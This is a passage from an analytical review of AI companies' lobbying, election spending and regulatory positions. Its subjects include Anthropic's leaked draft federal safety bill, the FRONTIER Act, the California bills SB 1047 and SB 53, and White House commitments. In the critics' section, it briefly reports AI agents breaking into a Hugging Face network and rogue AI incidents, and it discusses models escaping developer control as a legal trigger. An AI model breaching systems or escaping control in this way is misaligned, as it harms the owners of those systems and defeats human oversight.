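Tran and colleagues interpret the differences using a distinction from Roger Pielke, a scholar of science policy, between issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to one preferred policy, and honest brokers, who bring in evidence that keeps more options open. Tran and colleagues class businesses as issue advocates because their comments contain few outside sources and rely more on the company's own standing and experience. They class civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cite every kind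 of source at two to three times the rate businesses do.

The second label is too generous. A campaign group can cite thirty sources that all favour the same ban, and a company can discuss four options fairly without citing any. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment endorses or examine how commenters used each citation. Their results on self-citation also suggest that these roles vary more between organisations than between sectors.

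Tran and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that AI companies often call for "evidence-based policymaking" yet cite less evidence than most other organisations when a regulator asks for it. They suspect that the slogan is partly a way to delay regulation. Comments that cite little evidence are weak evidence of that, since a company may put its effort into meetings instead.

### Arguments that companies and officials share

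Hearings, unlike comments, give companies a senator's attention. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted passages of a few lines each into themes and looked for ideas that witnesses and senators shared. Only one person did the sorting, so the study can't show whether a second reader would have found the same themes.

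Leach writes that people from the technology industry overwhelmingly dominated the hearings, counting ten of sixteen participants. The appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses. It identifies eight as technology industry, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and five more had some present or past tie to the industry. Industry's share was 38 percent without those five and 62 percent with them. The higher figure includes people a company would be unlikely to choose to speak for it, such as Yoshua Bengio, an academic who had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Three of the eight industry witnesses were chief executives who spoke at a hearing on election deepfakes, and their interests may have little in common with a frontier developer's.

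Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas, namely that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. Senators sometimes repeated the industry's claims without their qualifications. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that these ideas make strict regulation seem futile or unpatriotic. For example, Blumenthal told the same hearing that a pause in development was not going to happen.

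It is less clear that the senators got these ideas from the companies. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before either executive Leach quotes on competition with other countries had testified. Leach also treats predictions of AI's future abilities as hype. Some of them look less extravagant now than they did in 2023, so a senator who believed them was not necessarily misled.

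*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the submissions that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon made in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Abiri, a law professor, calls the reasoning in them the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win a race against its rivals.

OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state AI laws could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google, also citing national security, asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Both companies tied their proposals quite directly to fears about national security, and the proposals would have saved them money.

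The case against Anthropic is weaker. Abiri quotes it as urging the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", and places this beside a warning about energy shortages. The quotation alone doesn't show whether Anthropic meant safety rules, building permits or the government's own purchasing rules. In the same submission, Anthropic asked for more oversight, requesting that federal agencies gain the ability to test any powerful AI system quickly.

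Abiri also cites Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years and argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Abiri thinks presenting the danger this way encourages companies to go faster. In 2026, however, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

Abiri selected the quotations to support a legal argument and did not count how often each company used the language of a race or asked for stronger rules. It is also hard to say who influenced whom, because companies that repeat a president's slogan may be flattering the government more than persuading it. The White House had set the goal of enhancing "America's global AI dominance" before it asked for advice, and Google's submission welcomed that goal in the same words.

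### Capture mechanisms in the news

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab and several other institutions have tried to catalogue every method by which the AI industry might capture regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports. They used these discussions and earlier studies to list 27 mechanisms in five categories, covering influence on policy, influence on public debate, conflicting roles, pressure within the market and evasion of the law. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances.

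The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that experts had collected during the project. The other 75 came from a Google News search for AI policy around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters reports because of the agency's reputation for accuracy, filtered the headlines by keyword, removed those that looked irrelevant, and sampled 75 of the remaining 181.

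How common industry influence seemed depended heavily on which articles were used. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that experts had collected but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 percent of the experts' articles and 5 percent of the Reuters reports. Lobbying may be rare in the Reuters reports because it happens in private and wire services seldom cover it.

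Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately and marked the mechanisms they found. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one in common in another 44, and none in common in the remaining 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. A different team could therefore have reached a final total other than 249.

Many of the instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires industry influence to produce a policy against the public interest. Apart from attempts to influence public debate, the most common category was evasion of the law, such as ignoring copyright or privacy rules, which may do serious harm but does not change the law.

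In 49 of the articles, the researchers found arguments that served to justify capture, which they sorted into 11 kinds. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Almost all of the 11 are reasons to regulate less or later. They do not include the argument that David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using, that AI is so frightening that the government must control it strictly. The most recent articles date from March 2025, so they cannot show how common that argument has become since.

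The researchers write that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or establish its causes, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Other evidence might justify that, but their count of tactics in 100 articles cannot, because it does not show how often the tactics worked.

### Lobbying budgets

Spending is easier to count because companies that lobby the US government must report the amount every quarter. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives the totals for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million, and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years.

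*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two developers together spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, a record for them, and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. Both still spend little by the standards of the technology industry. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six months. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) puts first-quarter lobbying spending by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

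These totals cover everything a company lobbies about, including social media laws for Meta and data centres for AI developers. Companies also do not have to report which side of a bill they took. Anthropic may have spent money to get a testing law passed and Meta to stop one, so their combined total measures how much they spent on lobbying but not which policies they supported.

An increase in lobbying does not show that lobbying is succeeding, because companies hire lobbyists when they expect new rules. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that spending jumped again in the third quarter, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation. A researcher who simply compared spending with legislation might find that regulation follows lobbying and wrongly conclude that the lobbying had failed or that the companies had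 wanted the rules all along.

Counts of people show industry's advantage in AI lobbying more clearly than spending figures do. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures from the consumer group Public Citizen cited by Wei and colleagues. Industry also accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year. These figures measure access to policymakers and don't show whose arguments prevailed.

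### Election spending

Much larger sums went into the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

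Two rival networks supplied the money. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Stan lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, as other large donors. Public First campaigns for stronger safeguards with substantial support from Anthropic.

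Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went towards elections. The gift could still help campaigns indirectly, by paying for other work and so freeing other donors' money for campaigns.

Sledge analysed Federal Election Commission records and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42 percent, for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, who was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. By Stan's slightly higher figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on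 AI safety.

The networks became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either network in close races lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

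The election results are a poor test of that claim. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans would therefore have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which suggests that the industry was unpopular for reasons that campaign money could not easily change.

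A super PAC can also influence politicians without winning elections, so a tally of wins and losses would miss some of its effects. Sledge describes how the AI committees copied the cryptocurrency industry's model of building a large fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules and rewarding possible allies in both parties. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores may decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Spending in safe seats can earn goodwill from people who are certain to be in Congress.

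Commercial interests could explain the contest between the networks, since investors in many AI companies have more to lose from strict rules than Anthropic does, but a difference of belief could explain it equally well. OpenAI's position is harder to summarise because the company supported state safety laws by the summer of 2026, while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a network that wanted to override them and that attacked the author of one. Brockman's gifts were personal, and a company does not control how its executives spend their own money, but legislators might still reasonably wonder which position to believe.

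Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger total of more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors. That figure counts donations, including those to groups that do not disclose their donors, whereas the $79 million is what super PACs spent on federal races. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank after the election. Months before the vote, Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counted $517 million in election spending by all corporations, already more than in the whole 2024 cycle.

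### From influence to a changed rule

Studies that recorded what companies argued for, or what experts thought they wanted, agree that industry mostly pressed for weak rules, delayed rules or one mild national rule in place of many state ones. This supports the theory that companies use weak rules to keep out strong ones more than it supports the theory that they use strict rules to hurt rivals. The studies also suggest that companies gain more by framing the debate and having access to officials than by supplying evidence.

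Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because Leach, Abiri and the AI Accountability Lab's researchers all started from the view that AI needs stronger regulation, and may have been quicker to notice arguments against regulation. Almost all of the material dates from before April 2025. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for mandatory testing or audits, and Public First has begun campaigning for stronger safeguards.

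None of the studies shows that industry influence changed a rule. Tran and colleagues could not test for this because many of the consultations they examined have not led to regulation. The interviews recorded opinions about influence, the studies of hearings and submissions recorded arguments, the news study recorded tactics, and spending reports record only what companies paid.

Research on other industries, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, gives no simple answer about how much businesses influence federal rules through their comments. Early studies found little sign of disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have more influence than other groups. But Alexander Love examined 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies'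 references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited and rejected comments from well-resourced groups, probably to protect the rule in court. Computational studies comparing large numbers of requests with final rules have found weak links at best.

Even when a policy change is public, its cause can be hard to identify. Abiri describes how China's government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI before issuing the final version in July 2023. This was a large concession to developers, but the government's deliberations are secret, and officials who wanted to catch up with the United States had their own reasons to drop the requirement.

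A convincing study would start with a binding draft, list the changes each company and each critic requested, and check which appeared in the final text. It would also need cases in which companies and their critics requested the same change, since officials might have made that change on its merits. Even then, the study would probably miss agenda-setting, the channel of influence that experts named most often in 2024. If companies set the agenda before anyone writes a draft, the remedy they most dislike may never appear in one, leaving researchers no text to compare.

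## Case reports of public positions, private requests and pledges

Leaks, public-records requests and executives' own accounts have occasionally revealed what an AI developer asked for in private, which readers can compare with what the company said in public. A gap between the two does not establish a motive, because the company may have changed its mind, settled for what it thought could pass, or concealed what it wanted. A few cases also cannot show how common such gaps are. The known cases are probably worse than average, because people tend to leak documents that embarrass someone, and reporters rarely write about a company that asked for the same thing in public and in private. Readers can similarly compare a developer's pledges with its conduct.

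### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability. Five weeks later, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had asked European officials for lighter treatment. In one of the documents TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests, dated September 2022, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. A high-risk label under the planned EU AI Act would have brought legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, but it placed separate duties on their developers.

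The contradiction is smaller than it appears, because OpenAI may have come to favour stricter rules in the eight months between the paper and Altman's testimony, during which it released ChatGPT. The positions are also compatible, because GPT-3 might have fallen below any threshold for a licence. But a change of mind does not explain why Altman said, about a week after the hearing, that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, a remark he withdrew within days. OpenAI seems to have been more comfortable with a licensing regime that nobody had drafted than with a detailed law that was about to apply to it. The papers do not show that OpenAI changed the law, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment.

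### Two Californian safety bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, made developers take positions on specific duties. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans explaining when they would shut a model down and giving enough detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. As the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* points out, the bill would have let the state's attorney general sue to enforce any part of it.

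OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, which is consistent with its request for a federal licensing agency. But Congress was not close to passing such a law, so defeating the state bill meant having no binding rule for the time being. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his own company, xAI, and added to its compliance costs. However, the bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing.

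Anthropic asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and then gave the amended version qualified support. In a letter of July 2024, it urged them to remove provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred and focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Legislators accepted several of its requests, including the removal of a planned state agency. In August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

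Amodei gave his account of the episode in a December 2026 post on X, described in 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He said he had thought a veto almost certain unless at least one large AI company was neutral. So he sketched several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor to repeat Anthropic's position.

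If this account is accurate, Anthropic's private requests matched its public ones. It also shows how much influence a developer can have over a rule meant to govern it. The amendments weakened the provision that most threatened developers, the power to sue before a disaster. Whether that was a good trade for public safety depends on how likely the original bill was to become law. Amodei put the chance near zero, but he had an interest in thinking so, and the veto of the weaker bill does not settle the question.

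SB 53, which California passed in 2025, required less, obliging large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In its endorsement, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic therefore had little to change in order to comply, though the endorsement contributed to its quarrel with the White House. OpenAI did not endorse the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have let OpenAI meet California's requirements through those commitments.

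Support for laws that go beyond a company's existing practice would be better evidence that it puts safety first. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei wrote that Anthropic later promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that it played a key part in passing an Illinois law he described as the strongest in the country. Readers can check the law's strength from its public text, but the evidence for Anthropic's contribution is mainly Amodei's own account.

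### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the draft represented the proposals in Anthropic's published framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

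Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government apparently could not block a model that threatened a similar loss in another way, such as by manipulating a financial market without hacking.

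Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves.

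To stop the model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's report. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

The draft would also preempt state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, while leaving laws on child safety and civil rights in place. Hashim reports that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger standard would require a new act of Congress.

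### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with a bill already before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists other sponsors from both parties and shows that it is pending in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

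| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at risk before the government can block a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Causes covered | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and some crimes by a model without human oversight; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control |
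| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal court, on a petition from Commerce |
| Evaluators | Need a licence, which Commerce can revoke | Register and certify themselves |
| Standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year | Commerce cannot set standards |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Other federal agencies | Cannot block a model for imminent catastrophic risk | Cannot suspend a model |
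| State laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Preempted | Preempted |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No express ban | Removed |

The 15-day figure comes from Chen Yuli (2026) of the Chinese outlet Huxiu, who also reports that the draft would require developers to protect internal whistleblowers.

Several features that drew criticism in Anthropic's draft are also in the FRONTIER Act. Both use thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Both stop other federal agencies from acting separately, and the FRONTIER Act explicitly applies its ban to the president. It also lets developers pay the auditors who check their compliance, but the payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

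The largest difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model first, on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and without warning the developer if there is no time. That provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary must decide within another 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, which they can overturn only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Breaking an order can cost a developer up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison.

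This procedure would stop a dangerous model sooner but also make a mistaken or vindictive order harder to challenge. A 45-day suspension with almost no access to a judge could seriously damage a company. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, given its dispute with the Department of War, and other developers might worry under a different administration.

The FRONTIER Act is also much stricter about evaluators. An organisation that wants to be an "independent verification organization" must show it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless it reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. FAI, a think tank, praises this design because verifiers can change their methods as the technology changes, without Congress having to write technical details into law.

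The act has weaknesses. The Commerce Department can raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring developers under the law, but it cannot lower them, even if cheaper models become dangerous. Verifiers can be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier could lose its licence but would not have to pay damages. Verifiers are to treat a model as safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a generous estimate of the benefits could help a model pass.

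*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, objects to preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations. It slightly overstates the second point. The act would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a safety incident confidentially, but it does not protect employees who do so from retaliation.

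### Comparison with Anthropic's own framework

Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft represented the Advanced AI Framework, which the company had published in June. The general structure does match, since both would use outside evaluators, a federal authority that could restrict models, and limits on arbitrary government action. The court petition is also consistent with Anthropic's public position, because the framework listed a requirement to go to court among its optional safeguards.

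The draft departs from Anthropic's framework in its treatment of evaluators. In the framework, Anthropic had called for published standards and warned against evaluator shopping. The draft would allow that practice by letting a developer hire and pay an evaluator that had certified itself, and it would give Commerce no power to correct the problem later.

The terms on preemption also changed. In June, as Quartz reported, Anthropic wanted state rules to yield only to a federal law at least as rigorous as its own proposals. The draft would have removed state powers in exchange for a federal regime weaker than the framework. Anthropic's public position had been among the best evidence that it would support rules against its own interest, and the draft considerably weakens that evidence.

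In other respects, the draft is closer to the framework. Automated AI research is one of the framework's four categories of risk but not one of the draft's three grounds for blocking a model, though Hashim says that other provisions in the draft address it. The draft also does not appear to give developers immunity in state courts. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that it preserved the role of state common law on liability, which could be very expensive for Anthropic after a disaster.

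Anthropic's proposed framework would apply above 10²⁵ training operations, while the FRONTIER Act starts at 10²⁶. The framework would require every covered developer to have an independent evaluator. The act requires a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Under the act, smaller frontier developers would need only an annual audit of whether they followed their own published plans. Anthropic's public proposal is therefore stricter than the act on coverage and outside evaluation, but its draft was weaker than the act in other respects.

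### The critics' case

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who had worked for stricter AI laws. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He had been on the same side as Anthropic in 2025, so his criticism is more informative than another attack from someone who opposes all regulation.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Auditors would have that incentive, though the draft would let developers pay for a rigorous audit, and some might do so for the sake of their reputations. Licensing would not remove the incentive, because developers under the FRONTIER Act would still choose their own verifiers, but it would let the government exclude the worst verifiers.

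Calvin pointed out that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but would not be told to weigh the harm to the public of leaving it available. The judge would hear about that danger anyway, because Commerce could not bring a case without it. The omission still matters in a close case, because a judge could read the list of required considerations as a sign of what Congress cared about most.

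Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. A state court today could at least consider such an order, and the draft would remove that power. The power is largely untested, so it is unclear how much would be lost. The criticism is strongest when considered alongside the ban on new standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime "that can evolve in time". AVERI has an interest in a larger role for serious auditors, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

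Chen's criticism of the threshold is weaker. Chen writes that no publicly disclosed AI incident has been serious enough to meet it. But the threshold concerns the harm a model could imminently cause, and an incident that caused little damage could reveal a much larger danger. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital network in July instead of Hugging Face, for example, the government might have had a plausible case before anyone died.

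Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for securing AI companies' systems and its provisions for containment failures and AI that automates AI research. These measures would presumably cost Anthropic money. He still concluded that the draft read as if business interests had won out over safety concerns, and that its timing made it worse, because rogue AI incidents over the summer had made stronger laws easier to pass.

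### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered the criticism within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the reply. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's framework could look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a few offices. The draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legal language.

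He conceded most on preemption, which he said should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to revise the text so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. The revision would leave states more power over evaluators than the FRONTIER Act does. Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the original but still unacceptable, because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had always set as its condition for accepting preemption.

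Cimino defended the role of the courts in blocking models. He compared the procedure with emergency action on workplace dangers and chemicals, and said that such a substantial power needed protection against abuse. He also agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz replied that a federal court can already order an employer to remove an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer, so Cimino's comparison supports acting first and hearing objections afterwards. He added that the government had in effect already done this to Anthropic's model Fable 5 without a proper procedure, and that a formal mechanism would be much better.

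Cimino is right that courts can act quickly, and a draft with an explicit emergency procedure could address much of the criticism. For example, a judge could suspend a model for a few days on limited evidence, then hear both sides. This would protect the public without letting an official keep a model off the market for weeks unchecked.

Cimino said that the threshold came directly from Californian law, and that it was probably time to reconsider it. The numbers match those in SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to identify the risks that a developer must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to limit when the government can stop a model. A high threshold might be sensible for deciding which risks need a written plan but too high for emergencies.

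Amodei went further on 7 December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic should now be judged by its actions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he described the document as less than a formal bill, said that his team had gone beyond its task, and admitted that he had not read it. According to 华尔街见闻, he took responsibility for two mistakes: making the text look like a complete bill and drafting its preemption clause too broadly. He said he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that if it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

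This is hard to reconcile with the company's first statement, in which a spokesperson called the document "this bill" and said that Congress should act on its policies. Both descriptions could be partly true if staff took the project more seriously than Amodei did. But the draft could do harm even if Amodei paid it little attention, because legislators can copy a company's text into a real bill.

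Anthropic had apparently published no revised text by 8 December. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that Amodei promised to support bills that fit the principles in his November essay, or to seek changes to existing bills. He also said federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic's response to the first serious bill of 2027 will be better evidence than the post.

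### What could explain the draft

Anthropic may have been protecting itself from the government. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, wrote that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. That fear would explain the court petition, the ban on action by other agencies, and perhaps the refusal to let Commerce license evaluators, since a hostile official could use licences against the company. It does not explain why state courts should lose the power to suspend a model, because the White House does not control them.

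The draft could also have been a compromise, though Anthropic did not need to offer so little in return for preemption. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit other regulation, and Republicans controlled both houses at the time. A company that sincerely wanted the strictest law it could get might have offered them preemption. But the FRONTIER Act gave the government more power and already had Republican sponsors.

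The draft's terms fit the theory of a weak rule that keeps out a strong one much better than the theory of a plan to crush smaller rivals. They would have given Anthropic predictable duties, cheap evaluators and protection from stricter state laws, which is what a company concerned mainly with profit would request. Chen argues that established companies could adapt to the rules most cheaply while newcomers would face high entry costs. But by Chen's own count, only five companies meet the thresholds in the framework on which Anthropic based the draft, so a plan to crush smaller rivals is not a convincing explanation. Carelessness and political caution could also have produced much of the same text, and the document alone is not enough to determine the cause.

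### The 2023 White House commitments

Public pledges are easier to study than private requests because they are on record and many companies make the same ones. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models with internal and outside experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish their models' limitations, research risks to society, and use AI on major social problems. Nine more companies joined later. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

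In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, which leaves an average of about 51 percent for the other 15.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 percent. This is worrying because stolen weights could give criminals or foreign governments a powerful model without the developer's safeguards.

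A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed. Companies have good reasons not to publish every detail of their security, but they could still have described their general approach or let an outside auditor confirm it. Some of the 16 companies mainly used or supplied other companies' models, so the commitments may have fitted them poorly. The scores are therefore better evidence of how far the public can verify the pledges than of how often companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend clearer commitments and disclosures that outsiders can verify.

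OpenAI's record shows that a developer can keep its pledges reasonably well and still resist giving anyone else the power to enforce them. It had the highest score for a set of pledges it could interpret for itself, but it had opposed SB 1047, which would have let a state official sue it.

### The pledges of late 2026

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has the same enforcement problem. It is "morally binding", so a company that breaks it could damage its reputation but would not be legally liable. Outsiders could confirm that a company had set up the promised board oversight, but they could not tell whether the board had ever overruled an executive unless the company published its decisions. The accord is also too recent to score meaningfully. Making it legally binding, as the White House was reportedly considering, would make more difference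 than adding promises.

On 30 November, Anthropic made a more specific pledge to wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help build later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the most dangerous levels of ability. At 14 days per generation, the pledge would add 84 days in total.

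Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step. A fixed number of days is at least easier to check than a promise to be careful. But the company decides which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended, and only people with access to its internal records could tell whether researchers had used a new model too soon.

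## Experiments on disclosure and on who pays the auditor

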